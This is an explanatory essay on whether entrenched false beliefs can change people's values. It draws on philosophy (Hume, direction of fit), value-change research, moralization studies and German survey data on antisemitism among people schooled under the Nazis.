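# Can Entrenched False Beliefs Change People's Values?

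## What counts as a change of values

People can absorb a false picture of the world from schools, state broadcasters or partisan news channels and believe it for decades. They often hold harsher or otherwise different moral views than people who were never exposed to it. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have asked whether such people have different values or ordinary values combined with false beliefs. The answer affects what anyone can do to change their moral views. If only the factual beliefs are wrong, accepting good evidence should undo the change in their moral judgments. If their values have changed, they may all accept the evidence and still judge as before. The question now also applies to AI chatbots, because people consult them about both facts and moral choices.

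In everyday speech, people use the word "values" for several different things. A newspaper may report that a country's values are shifting when pollsters asked only about one policy.

### Beliefs, attitudes, norms and values

In a hypothetical town, residents are about to vote on barring one immigrant group from public housing. For years, one voter has heard the false claim that members of this group commit most of the town's violent crime. The voter intends to vote yes.

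The idea about crime is a *factual belief*, a view about how the world is that evidence, in this case police records, can show to be true or false. The voter's dislike of the group is an *attitude*, a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular person, group or policy. Approval of the housing plan is also an attitude, and a separate one, since someone may dislike the group and still think the plan goes too far. The voter also supposes that nearly everyone on the street will vote yes. This is a *perceived norm*, which is what a person thinks others around them do or approve of. A perceived norm is strictly a factual belief about other people, and it can be just as wrong, but it has its own name because it can lead someone to go along with the plan without thinking it any good.

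*Values* are broader. They are standards of what matters, such as fairness or security, that guide judgment across many situations. This voter cares about safety when voting, buying a car, or choosing a way home at night.

Suppose the voter says that keeping the group apart is important because it keeps the children safe. Separation then has *instrumental value*, meaning that it matters only because the voter believes it serves something else. Safety is a *final value* because it matters to the voter for its own sake. If the voter stopped holding the belief about crime, separation should lose its importance. If the voter still wants separation where nobody is in danger, and for no further purpose, separation has become a final value, which is a change of values in the fullest sense. In a more modest change, the voter keeps the same final values but weighs them differently, for example by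 still caring about fairness but less than before.

A belief can change which choices people favour without changing their values. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) measured the values of 1,724 people, most of them in the United States, and then gave them hypothetical choices while varying the facts. When the choice was whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job, some participants read that the applicant had suffered discrimination on the labour market, and others that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. In the discrimination version, people who cared more about equality and justice viewed hiring him more favourably, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of importance. In the harassment version, people who cared more about equality and justice viewed hiring him less favourably, by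 0.32 points. The pattern was similar for personal security when the choice was a shared car ride. People who valued security more were more favourable towards a driver whose reviews praised his care, and less favourable towards one who seemed to have come straight from a party.

These cases were hypothetical and participants had no history with them, but the result fits the example that Ponizovskiy and colleagues give. People who think immigration is dangerous may oppose it because they value security, while others who value security just as much may support it if they see no threat. A harsh attitude is therefore poor evidence that someone holds harsh values.

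### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from values by their *direction of fit*. Beliefs should match the world, while values, like desires, set out how the world should be. The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) explains that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the same contrast in terms of success, since a belief is true or false and a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied.

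The voter's belief about crime is like the detective's list, and the voter should drop it if the records contradict it. The voter's concern for fairness is like the shopper's list. Learning that the town treats some people unfairly gives the voter no reason to care less about fairness, and some reason to change the town.

In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a definition. On his account, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so, whereas a desire tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring the thing about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that this depends on what counts as a perception. If a mere appearance is enough, the account is wrong. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing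 that the road is dry. If the person must take the appearance as accurate, or as evidence, that is already a belief, and the account explains belief in terms of belief. They also give two counterexamples. Fred sees black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will stay dry. Sue wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it when they begin to lose.

This objection seems right as an attack on a definition. It is weaker against using direction of fit to sort beliefs from desires, since Sobel and Copp agree that the two answer to different norms. Fred's case is important here because his confidence does not change, yet what he has is still a belief about the weather. Similarly, a voter who dismisses the police records is being stubborn about a fact, and we can't infer a value from that.

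### Schwartz's circle of values

Most research on whether values change uses a scheme that Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began developing in the early 1990s. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs, by which he means emotionally charged convictions about what is desirable, not factual claims that evidence could refute. Values apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. People also rank their values, and this ranking guides their actions because almost any choice serves one value at the expense of another.

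Schwartz distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to lead a person to opposite choices.

| Group | Values in it | What it emphasises | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare and interests of others | Self-enhancement |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restriction, resistance to change | Openness to change |
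| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement, partly hedonism | One's own interests, success and dominance | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | Independence and readiness for change | Conservation |

The voter's concern for fairness belongs to universalism, which covers equality and justice for all people, and the concern for safety belongs to security. Universalism conflicts most with power, and security with the values of independence and novelty. The two are therefore not opposites on the circle, and a person can value both highly. They conflict in the housing ballot because the voter falsely believes that the town can gain a lot of one by giving up some of the other.

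Schwartz also holds that a value influences action only when the situation makes it relevant and the person considers it important. So a false alarm could make someone think more about security, and harden a judgment, without changing how they rank security among their values.

Researchers measure the ranking by questionnaire. In a common one, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks that everyone in the world should have equal opportunities, and answer "How much like you is this person?" Researchers usually then subtract each respondent's average answer from their score for each value, so that the score shows how much the value matters to them relative to their other values.

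### The correction test

A *correction test* checks whether a changed judgment remains after the person has accepted that the belief behind it was false. A little arithmetic shows what such a test can establish. Let the voter score the housing plan like this:

score = H − w × U

H is the harm the voter believes the plan will prevent, U is the unfairness it does to the group, and w is the weight of a unit of unfairness relative to a unit of harm. The voter supports the plan if H − wU is above zero. If U is 4, w is 1, and the voter believes the plan will prevent 8 units of harm, the score is 8 − 4 = 4, and the voter supports it. The voter then learns and accepts that the plan would prevent only 1 unit. The score falls to 1 − 4 = −3, so the voter should now oppose the plan. If the voter still supports it, 1 − 4w must be above zero, which means w has fallen to less than 0.25, a quarter of its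 earlier value.

The vote before the correction revealed far less. With H at 8, anyone whose w is below 2 votes yes, including people who care about fairness nearly twice as much as this voter does.

The sum limits what an investigator can conclude in three ways. First, the test measures only the current w. Continued support for the plan shows that w has fallen only if someone knows it was once 1, since a person who never cared about fairness would also keep supporting the plan. Second, the test can miss a fall in w. A voter whose w has dropped from 1 to 0.5 gets 1 − 2 = −1 and switches to opposing the plan, as would a voter whose w stayed at 1. If the true figure had been 3 units, the threshold would have been 0.75 and the test would have detected the drop. A judgment that returns to normal after a correction is therefore weaker evidence of intact values than it seems. Third, if the true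 figure is zero, the score is −4w, which cannot be positive however little the voter cares about fairness, so support that persists after a complete debunking must come from something the sum leaves out.

There are several candidates for that something, and most of them also threaten the inference when the true figure is 1.

The voter may not have believed the correction, and even partial disbelief can be enough to keep the vote the same. Someone who hears "1", suspects the police of playing things down and privately settles on 5 gets 5 − 4 = +1 and still votes yes, with w unchanged. Asking for the voter's own estimate might identify this person, but asking "do you accept the new figure?" will not.

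Another false belief could also make the total positive. Perhaps the voter also thinks that the group costs the town jobs, and counts that as 4 further units of harm. The total is then 1 + 4 − 4 = +1. More subtly, a false belief can change U. If years of broadcasts have persuaded the voter that members of the group have good homes elsewhere and would lose almost nothing under the plan, the voter may put the unfairness at half a unit instead of 4. The total is then 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, with fairness still at full weight. Ponizovskiy and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern, in which the facts determine which choice a value supports.

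Dislike may also remain after the reason for it has gone. We can add it to the score as an extra term. If the voter dislikes the group so much that keeping it away is worth more than 3 units in itself, support survives with w still at 1. This is a change in the voter's attitude rather than their values. A perceived norm can add to the score in the same way, when the voter takes comfort in voting yes along with the neighbours.

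One way to tell dislike from a lower w is to offer the voter a plan with the same small benefit and the same unfairness, but aimed at people the voter has no feelings about. The voter should be more willing to exclude them too if he or she has come to care less about fairness in general, but not if he or she merely dislikes the original group. A value is defined as something that guides judgment across many situations, so a single question about one group cannot show whether the voter's values have changed.

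### How stable values normally are

Anyone who claims that false beliefs changed a population's values needs to know how much values change anyway. Researchers usually report the correlation between two measurements of the same people's values. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reviews earlier research that found correlations of about .90 over a month and about .60 over two years in samples without particular upheavals.

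Most of the longer-term evidence comes from Europe. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. The correlation between the first and last measurements averaged .441 across nine values. Between neighbouring waves, only one to three years apart, it averaged .533. If real change accounted for most of the gap below 1, the correlation should have fallen much further over the twelve years, so a good part of the gap is probably noise in the answers. The average correlation between each person's own ranking of the values in 2008 and in 2020 was .610. It was lowest among Millennials (.477) and highest among Baby-boomers (.643).

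Values settle with age, though not completely. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in two German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18 and found correlations over that period of .30 to .56, depending on the value. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, tracked 2,875 Australian adults over two years and found that the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, whereas personality traits showed no such pattern. If that holds generally, a voter who once ranked fairness near the top is less likely to lose it than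 one who ranked it in the middle.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as education, emigration, economic upheaval and war, or simply the passing of time. The combined effect was .328, which is usually considered small. Effects on the conservation values of security, conformity and tradition were notably larger after economic events in a region (.790) and after war or terrorist attacks (.936).

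These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. I², a standard index of disagreement between studies, was 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation in results reflects something other than sampling chance. Pop and David themselves consider this too high for a single overall effect. The war figure rests on three samples and the economic figure on two. The war row also seems to contain a misprint. It gives 5.847 as both the standard error and the test statistic, but the variance beside it, 0.026, and the confidence interval both imply a standard error of about 0.16. Pop and David attribute the huge standard error to small samples and mixed ages, but a copying error is the simpler explanation, and if that is what happened, the estimate itself may be sound.

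A more serious problem is that the pooled effects probably measure how far values moved, not which way. Pop and David predicted that values would change but didn't predict a direction, and the pooled effects are positive for all four groups of values, including opposing ones. Relative priorities cannot all rise together. Noise alone will also push a measure of the size of change above zero. The passage of time without any event was associated with a shift of .456 in conservation values, larger than the .322 for education. The meta-analysis makes it plausible that wars and economic shocks change values more than ordinary life does, but it cannot supply a rate at which events change values, and none of its categories isolates a false belief.

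Bardi and colleagues provide a better guide to what genuine change looks like. They tested whether values shift one at a time or together in four longitudinal studies: 811 pupils in and around Germany over nine months, two groups of British students (129 over a year, 119 over three months), and 135 Australian adults over two years. In each study, they measured how much each person changed on each value and looked at which changes went together. The pattern largely matched Schwartz's circle. When one value gained importance, its neighbours tended to gain slightly and the values opposite tended to lose. Among the pupils, for instance, universalism and benevolence fell on average while power and achievement rose.

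The pattern was loose, as two dimensions captured only about a third of the variation in the change scores and a few values turned up in the wrong place. Three of the studies scored values relative to each person's average, so a gain in one value required a loss elsewhere, though not necessarily on the opposite side of the circle. With only two measurements per person, it was also impossible to tell lasting change from temporary change, such as the rise in security values after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which later subsided.

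Even so, the finding can supplement the correction test. If the voter's w has really collapsed, the effects should extend beyond one housing plan. Benevolence should tend to fall along with universalism, and power should tend to rise. If a voter has turned harsh towards one group but the rest of their questionnaire answers look as they did ten years ago, dislike or a surviving false belief is the more likely explanation.

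In the Australian study, people who had gone through more life-changing events between the two surveys showed more overall value change (a correlation of .25), while older people showed a little less (−.15). Tradition was the only individual value that changed more in people who had gone through more such events, and it changed in no consistent direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest that what changes depends on the event and on how the person interprets it. If so, false beliefs could influence value change by leading people to misinterpret events, but the study did not measure interpretations.

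Values change most in childhood and adolescence. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether incoherent values predict which young people will change. It combined 13 samples from seven cultures, covering 7,126 young people, with average starting ages between 6 and 15. The researchers calculated how poorly each child's first answers fitted Schwartz's circle of values. A child who prizes both obedience and independence, or who ranks neighbouring values far apart, scores as incoherent. Children with more incoherent values changed more afterwards. The pooled correlation was between .15 and .40, depending on the measure, and 80 of the 88 separate correlations were positive and significant. The link was stronger when answers were compared with the typical structure among the child's peers rather than with Schwartz's ideal circle, and it barely varied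 with age.

The 88 correlations overlap heavily because they come from the same children, scored in up to eight ways, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis. Careless answers could also explain the link. A child who ticks boxes carelessly in the first survey will seem to have incoherent values, and will seem to have changed once the answers become more careful. Daniel and colleagues reduce that worry somewhat by also fitting trends over three or more surveys, where the link persists. If the link is real, children whose values have not yet settled into a pattern are the most likely to change their priorities, whatever they believe about the world.

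## How a false belief could turn into a new value

Values do change, especially in young people, but that doesn't show that a false belief can change them. There is an old philosophical argument that it can't, and anyone who disagrees has to explain where the argument goes wrong.

### The sceptical argument

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People learn what causes what by reasoning, he thought, but this matters to them only if they already care about the cause or the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of someone who is sure that a particular antibiotic cures a particular infection but has no inclination to take it. To be moved to take it, they must also believe that they have the infection, and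 either want to be cured or judge that they ought to treat it.

Hume thought a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may depend on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may have chosen a means that won't achieve the end. In both cases the mistake is in the belief, and Hume thought the person loses the desire as soon as they see the mistake. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it's delicious stops wanting it once someone convinces him it isn't. The voter in the housing ballot makes both mistakes, fearing a crime wave that doesn't exist and backing a plan that would barely reduce crime. If the voter realized this, Hume would expect them to stop supporting the plan but still care as much about safety and fairness.

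Applied to entrenched false beliefs, the argument needs three premises:

- A factual belief moves people only through something they already care about.
- People stop wanting a means once they see that it does not serve their end.
- Living with a belief for years does not change, in any other way, what people care about for its own sake.

If all three premises are true, a false belief can misdirect a person's values but never replace them, and accepting a correction will undo the damage. Hume was writing about what reasoning can do, so a sceptic has to add the last premise to cover everything else that happens to people who hold a false belief for a long time.

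Philosophers have debated the first premise at length. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains that some of them think moral beliefs can motivate people without a separate desire, because such beliefs have both directions of fit. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) points out that many of Hume's critics accept that a desire precedes normal action. For May, the open question is whether the desire must also precede the judgment that the action is right.

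Even if Hume's critics are right, it makes little difference here, because they have moral beliefs in mind, and the voter's false belief is about crime rates. Suppose the voter concludes from the crime claim that the group deserves to be kept out, and that this conclusion motivates the voter without any earlier desire. A voter who gives up the crime claim still loses the reason for that conclusion, so correction should still work.

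The other two premises are easier to challenge. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a modern version of Hume's view, on which reasoning can change a desire only if one of its premises is already a desire. This limit applies only to reasoning, so it leaves open whether repetition, disgust, guilt or new friends can change what people want without giving them an argument. Someone who accepts Hume's view can therefore still think that a lie can end up changing a person's values.

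### Means that become ends

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that people can keep wanting a means after it no longer serves its end. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them, which he called functional autonomy. In one example, a man first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later, as a wealthy banker, he no longer needs a sailor's wage but still craves the sea. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money.

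At first, the voter would value separation only as a supposed means to safety. After years of choosing streets and schools with separation in mind, the voter comes to feel that neighbourhoods simply should be separate. By the time someone produces the police records, the voter no longer wants separation for the sake of safety, so the records make no difference.

Besides anecdotes, Allport cited experiments, mostly on animals. Rats that learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. One experimenter made rats scratch their ears by applying collodion, a solution that dries to a film. A month after the start, they were still scratching far more than other rats, though a microscope showed no irritation. Industrial workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

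In each case behaviour outlasted its original cause, but scratching is not a value, and Allport acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the rats ever stopped. The human anecdotes are more relevant, but they are also easier to explain in another way. For instance, the banker may miss the freedom of life at sea, in which case the sea is still a means to an end, but the end is now freedom rather than a wage.

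Allport also accepted an objection that narrows his theory. The psychologist William McDougall had asked why, if means turn into motives, people don't feel a growing urge to use skills they have perfected, such as walking or getting dressed. Allport replied that a habit usually stops motivating people once they have perfected it, and that only unfinished skills and projects drive them. If he was right, a voter who crosses the street automatically has acquired a habit but no new motive. A campaign to keep the town separate is more likely to create one, because there is always another street or school to fight over.

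If habit had turned separation into a final value, whether people still valued it after the crime claim was corrected should depend more on how long and how actively they had practised it than on how firmly they had believed the claim. Someone who had believed the claim for as many years, but lived far from the group and never acted on it, should stop valuing separation more easily. Those who still value it should also feel no need to find a new danger to justify it. Allport made no such comparison. His evidence makes it plausible that people can keep wanting a means after the reason for it is gone, but it is weak evidence that this happens with moral values.

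### Matters of fact that become matters of right and wrong

*Moralization* is the process by which someone comes to see a matter of taste or prudence as a matter of right and wrong. A factual belief can set it off by arousing anger, disgust or guilt, which makes the person feel that the thing is wrong. The belief can also lead the person to connect the thing with a principle they already hold, which the psychologist Paul Rozin calls *moral piggybacking*. For example, someone who learns that cigarette smoke harms children can condemn smoking near them without adopting a new principle, because they already believe it is wrong to hurt a child.

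Piggybacking is compatible with the sceptic's view, because the belief only brings a new case under an existing principle, and the case should drop out when the belief does. Emotion is harder for the sceptic to deal with. Hume described resentment as a desire for the punishment of someone who has injured us, regardless of any advantage to ourselves, so a voter who believes the crime claim may want the group to suffer even if this makes nobody safer. Hume would expect the resentment to end when the belief does, but feelings sometimes last longer than the beliefs that caused them. Allport cites a writer who had traced his terror of locomotives to an early fright and knew that he no longer had any particular reason to be afraid, but was still terrified. If anger or disgust can outlast belief in the crime claim in the same way, the voter may go on treating the group's presence as a wrong. That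 would contradict the premise that living with a belief has no effects beyond those of reasoning.

In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) describe an early survey of Americans' views on smoking by Rozin and Singh (1999). Disgust at smoking was a better predictor of how immoral people considered it than the belief that smoking is harmful. There was also some evidence that people who thought second-hand smoke was harmful were more likely to call smoking immoral. But a single survey can't establish whether the moral judgment came first, and people may find smoking disgusting because they already think it is immoral.

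Feinberg and colleagues tracked how people's moral views on eating meat changed over time. In their first study, 611 psychology students in Toronto answered at least one of three questionnaires during a course whose lecturer often discussed animal suffering. Of the 135 who answered all three, 48 came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue. In the second study, 239 American meat-eaters watched videos of animal suffering over about a month and answered four questionnaires. Fifty-seven came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, 46 hardly changed, and 136 came to see it as slightly less of one. The scores of the 136 fell by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, while those of the 57 rose by about 1.2.

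The third study repeated the course of videos with 350 frequent meat-eaters who had said at the start that eating meat was not at all immoral. Forty-six of them moralized it. The published sizes of the three groups add up to 288, although the statistical tests cover all 350 people. The number who moved away is given as 136, the same as in the second study. That figure was probably copied by mistake, in which case the true number would be 198.

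This study also shows most clearly how the belief affected people's values. People who thought that animals suffer more were more likely to moralize eating meat, but that link vanished once the researchers controlled for moral emotions and piggybacking. The belief apparently mattered because of the feelings it aroused and the principles it led people to apply. People who regarded being moral as central to who they were changed most readily. Each extra point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of change by 2.88, and a strong prior concern about harm also raised them. A sceptic would expect this, since the people who changed were largely those who already held the values that the videos appealed to.

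No comparison group watched anything else, so it is hard to be sure the videos caused the change. Sorting people by how much they changed also makes it likely that one group will show a rise, and the questions about piggybacking resembled those about moralization. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a moral conviction may be very hard to undo once it passes a threshold, but they did not test this or follow up with anyone after the last questionnaire.

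Experiments give firmer evidence that beliefs about harm cause moralization. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) had 196 Americans read about a person who goes to a crowded festival while ill. They randomly varied whether the illness was highly contagious or not contagious at all, and whether the person had oozing boils or no symptoms. Contagion made people treat the outing as much more of a moral issue, accounting for about a third of the variation in their ratings. The boils made no detectable difference. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, report three studies in which perceived harm explained much of the connection between disgust and moral condemnation, and in many cases all of it. Disgust may therefore be less important than the smoking survey suggested. Feinberg and colleagues'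 results can't show how much disgust matters by itself, because they averaged it together with guilt, shame, anger, outrage and sadness.

In another experiment, Pratt and colleagues told some of 282 participants that using sleep aids causes 2,000 extra traffic deaths a year, and others that it prevents 2,000. Other groups read matching claims about giving up sleep aids. The average moralization score rose from 1.49 to 1.70 out of 5, and the rise did not differ reliably between claims of harm caused and harm prevented. Some of these contradictory claims had to be false, so people evidently moralize in response to false information as well as true. The rise was small, though, and every participant read some claim about deaths, so part of the rise could come from asking the same questions twice.

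If moralization had produced a new value, some people would accept that a practice harms nobody and still call it wrong in itself, and those with the strongest feelings about it should be the most likely to do so. None of these researchers withdrew a claim about harm and then asked people again whether the practice was wrong. They have good evidence that a belief about harm can turn an issue into a moral one, but no evidence that people still see it as a moral issue after the belief is corrected.

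### Justifying what one has already done

Suppose the voter owns a flat and once refused to rent it to a family from the group because of the crime claim. Years later, the voter accepts that the claim was false. The refusal now looks cruel and pointless, and the voter cannot take it back. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people find it unpleasant when their conduct conflicts with their convictions, and they try to reduce the conflict, often by changing the conviction to fit the conduct. The voter might decide that fairness to families like that one was never so important, which would lower w in the correction test's scoring.

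If this happens, a belief can change people's values through what it leads them to do, which the sceptic's last premise rules out. The timing would also be awkward for Hume, because the correction would change the voter's values just when Hume would expect everything to return to normal.

However, the voter could more easily reject the police records, or plead good faith, having sincerely believed the claim when turning the family away. Neither response requires the voter to value fairness any differently. Feinberg and colleagues found a hint that people prefer to adjust their factual beliefs rather than their values. In their third study, people who moralized eating meat more strongly also tended to agree more that eating meat was necessary for survival and that others expected it of them. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that these people may have been rationalizing a habit they had begun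 to think was wrong.

In the usual laboratory test of dissonance, known as induced compliance, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter stresses to some of them that they are free to refuse, and gives the others no real choice. People who chose freely can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so dissonance theory predicts that they will shift further towards the position they defended.

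Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. The study had nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Whether people were free to refuse the writing task made no significant difference to how much their attitudes changed, according to the summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024). But people who wrote against their own view did change their attitudes more than people who wrote on a neutral subject.

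So the writing probably did change attitudes, but the theory's explanation of why is now in doubt. People who spend time composing arguments for a position may persuade themselves, which would be ordinary reasoning and wouldn't count against Hume. The experiment also involved only a single attitude and a short essay, which makes it very different from a case involving a value and a family without a flat.

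A better test would compare people who had believed the same falsehood equally firmly. If self-justification creates new values, then after the correction, those who had hurt someone because of the belief should care less about fairness, including fairness towards other groups, than those who had done nothing. Without such a comparison, the case for this explanation is weak, and the replication has weakened it further.

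### Taking on the norms of a group

A false belief can also change whom a person spends time with. The voter, alarmed by the crime claim, goes to a meeting of residents who want the group out. The people there are friendly and have views on many other subjects, such as how strictly to bring up children or whether courts are too lenient. At first the voter goes along with what seem to be the shared views and keeps quiet about any disagreement. After a few years, the voter may come to share their standards. When the voter stops believing the crime claim, the friendships and the standards learned from them remain. This again contradicts the premise that a belief can affect final values only through reasoning.

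Group influence can be distinguished from other causes because the voter should also have moved towards the other members on subjects unrelated to crime. The change should come after joining, and it should depend more on staying in the group than on continuing to believe the claim. Someone who has adopted the group's standard, rather than just going along with it, should still give the same answers in private and after learning that the other members have changed their minds.

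There is good evidence that behaviour spreads through groups. Scientific American's *Speakeasy Smoking?* describes findings from Framingham, a Massachusetts town where researchers tracked residents for decades. In the early 1970s, 65 per cent of those in their forties smoked regularly, and by 2001 only 22 per cent smoked daily. Smokers tended to quit together, and when one quit, that person's friends became 36 per cent more likely to quit. Some of this may be because friends were already alike or saw the same health campaigns. In any case, a person can stop smoking to please friends without thinking that smoking is wrong.

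Feinberg and colleagues describe how a moral conviction might spread in the same way. A few early converts refuse the meat dish at a family dinner, some relatives become curious and then convinced, and eventually so many people hold the conviction that the rest adopt it to fit in. They acknowledge that this is conjecture, and the last people to join would have changed what they profess but not necessarily what they value.

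Selection makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people who already care little about fairness may be the ones drawn to such a meeting, in which case the group did not give them their values. The radio experiment in Rwanda and the case of extremist recruits who learn the ideology only after joining, both covered in later sections, are more direct evidence of how norms work. On general grounds, group influence seems the most promising of these explanations for a lasting change, because it is the only one in which other people keep reinforcing the new standard after the belief is gone.

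### The same routes for true beliefs

None of this requires the original belief to be false. Pratt and colleagues give two historical cases that fit the same pattern. In the nineteenth century a writer on health, Adam Clarke, claimed that masturbation had done humanity more damage than plague, war or smallpox, and condemned it as immoral. In the twentieth century most people regarded smoking as a personal choice until it became clear that second-hand smoke harms children, and then many came to see it as wrong. Clarke was mistaken about the harm, and the critics of smoking were right. (Clarke may have disapproved first and found the harm afterwards, since some psychologists think that perceived harm is more often a result of moral condemnation than its cause.)

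True beliefs can change values through the other routes just as false ones can. Someone who avoids smoky rooms to protect their lungs may come to want smoke-free places for no further reason, and someone who joins a campaign over second-hand smoke may adopt the campaigners' views on many other issues. A lasting change in someone's values is therefore not evidence that anyone deceived them.

When people accept that a belief they held was false, researchers can check whether the moral judgment it supported remains. They can't do this with second-hand smoke, because the evidence of harm has held up. People who condemn smoking still believe that second-hand smoke is harmful, so nobody can tell whether they would condemn smoking without that belief.

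## Growing up under two German dictatorships

From 1933 to 1945, German schools taught children that Jews were inferior and dangerous. After the war, the Allies rewrote the curriculum and took over the newspapers, and antisemitism, once state policy, became a public taboo. Germans who were children under the Nazis have spent most of their lives in a country that officially rejects what they learned at school. If false beliefs learned early can change people's values permanently, the effect should show in this generation.

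East Germans then lived under a second dictatorship, a Communist one, until 1990. They emerged with different views from West Germans about what the state should provide, though it is much less clear that anyone had to deceive them into those views.

### Seven questions about Jews

In 1996 and 2006, interviewers for the German General Social Survey asked a representative sample seven questions about Jews. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Voigtländer and Voth analysed the answers of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, leaving out anyone with a foreign parent or grandparent. They coded the answers, which ran from 1 to 7, so that 7 is always the most hostile. Their earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), gives the full wording of the questions. Interviewers also asked three of the seven questions about other minorities,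 such as Turks and asylum seekers.

| Statement or question, shortened | Hostile answers (5 to 7) | What it mainly measures | Also asked about other minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews have too much influence in the world | 27.2% | Factual belief | No |
| Jews are partly responsible for their own persecution | 17.0% | Factual belief, mixed with blame | No |
| Jews exploit the Nazi past for their own advantage | 45.7% | Factual belief, mixed with blame | No |
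| I am ashamed of German crimes against Jews | 13.1% | Moral feeling | No |
| Jews in Germany should have equal rights | 21.5% | Attitude close to a value | Yes |
| How would you feel about a Jew marrying into your family? | 25.7% | Attitude to the group | Yes |
| How would you feel about a Jewish neighbour? | 11.8% | Attitude to the group | Yes |

The sorting in the third column is rough. How much influence Jews have is a question of fact, but "too much" also depends on how much the respondent thinks any group should have. Someone who believes that Jews secretly direct banks and governments will think that is too much by almost any standard, so the answer mostly reflects the belief. The question on equal rights comes closest to measuring a value because it applies a general standard, equality before the law, to one group. Objecting to a Jewish neighbour is an attitude. About half the respondents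 chose the midpoint on the neighbour and marriage questions, presumably because they did not care either way.

### Comparing people by year of birth

Voigtländer and Voth used two measures. One is the average of all seven answers, which they call broad antisemitism. The other is the share of "committed" antisemites, people who answered 6 or 7 on each of the questions about influence, responsibility for persecution, and exploiting the past. About 4 per cent of Germans met that definition.

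They then compared people born in different decades. About 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, were committed antisemites, compared with around 3 per cent of those born after 1950. After adjusting for sex, education, town size and a few other characteristics, they estimated that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6 per cent. That made the 1930s generation roughly two and a half times as likely to be committed antisemites. Their average score on the seven questions was also 0.35 points higher than other Germans' average of 3.15.

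Everyone born in 1935 is the same age in any one survey, either 61 or 71, which makes it hard to separate the effect of generation from that of age. Older people may be more prejudiced simply because they are older, and the main regressions do not control for age. But if age explained the whole difference, people born in the 1910s and 1920s should have been more extreme than those born in the 1930s. Instead, the share of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s was more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after.

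That argument works better for the committed measure than for the broad one. When the two economists compared the 1930s generation only with other people born before 1950, the difference in committed antisemitism fell from 5.8 to 3.9 points, but the difference in the broad score fell proportionally more, from 0.35 to 0.20. In the working paper, broad antisemitism declines from each generation to the next, with no visible rise for the Nazi years. Much of the 0.35 may therefore reflect age, or a general softening of attitudes among people born later.

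The data would allow a better check. People born in the 1940s were as old in 2006 as people born in the 1930s were in 1996, so comparing the two groups at those dates would hold age constant. A change of textbooks that reached some regions before others would separate schooling from age even more cleanly, but the Nazis changed what schools taught across the whole country.

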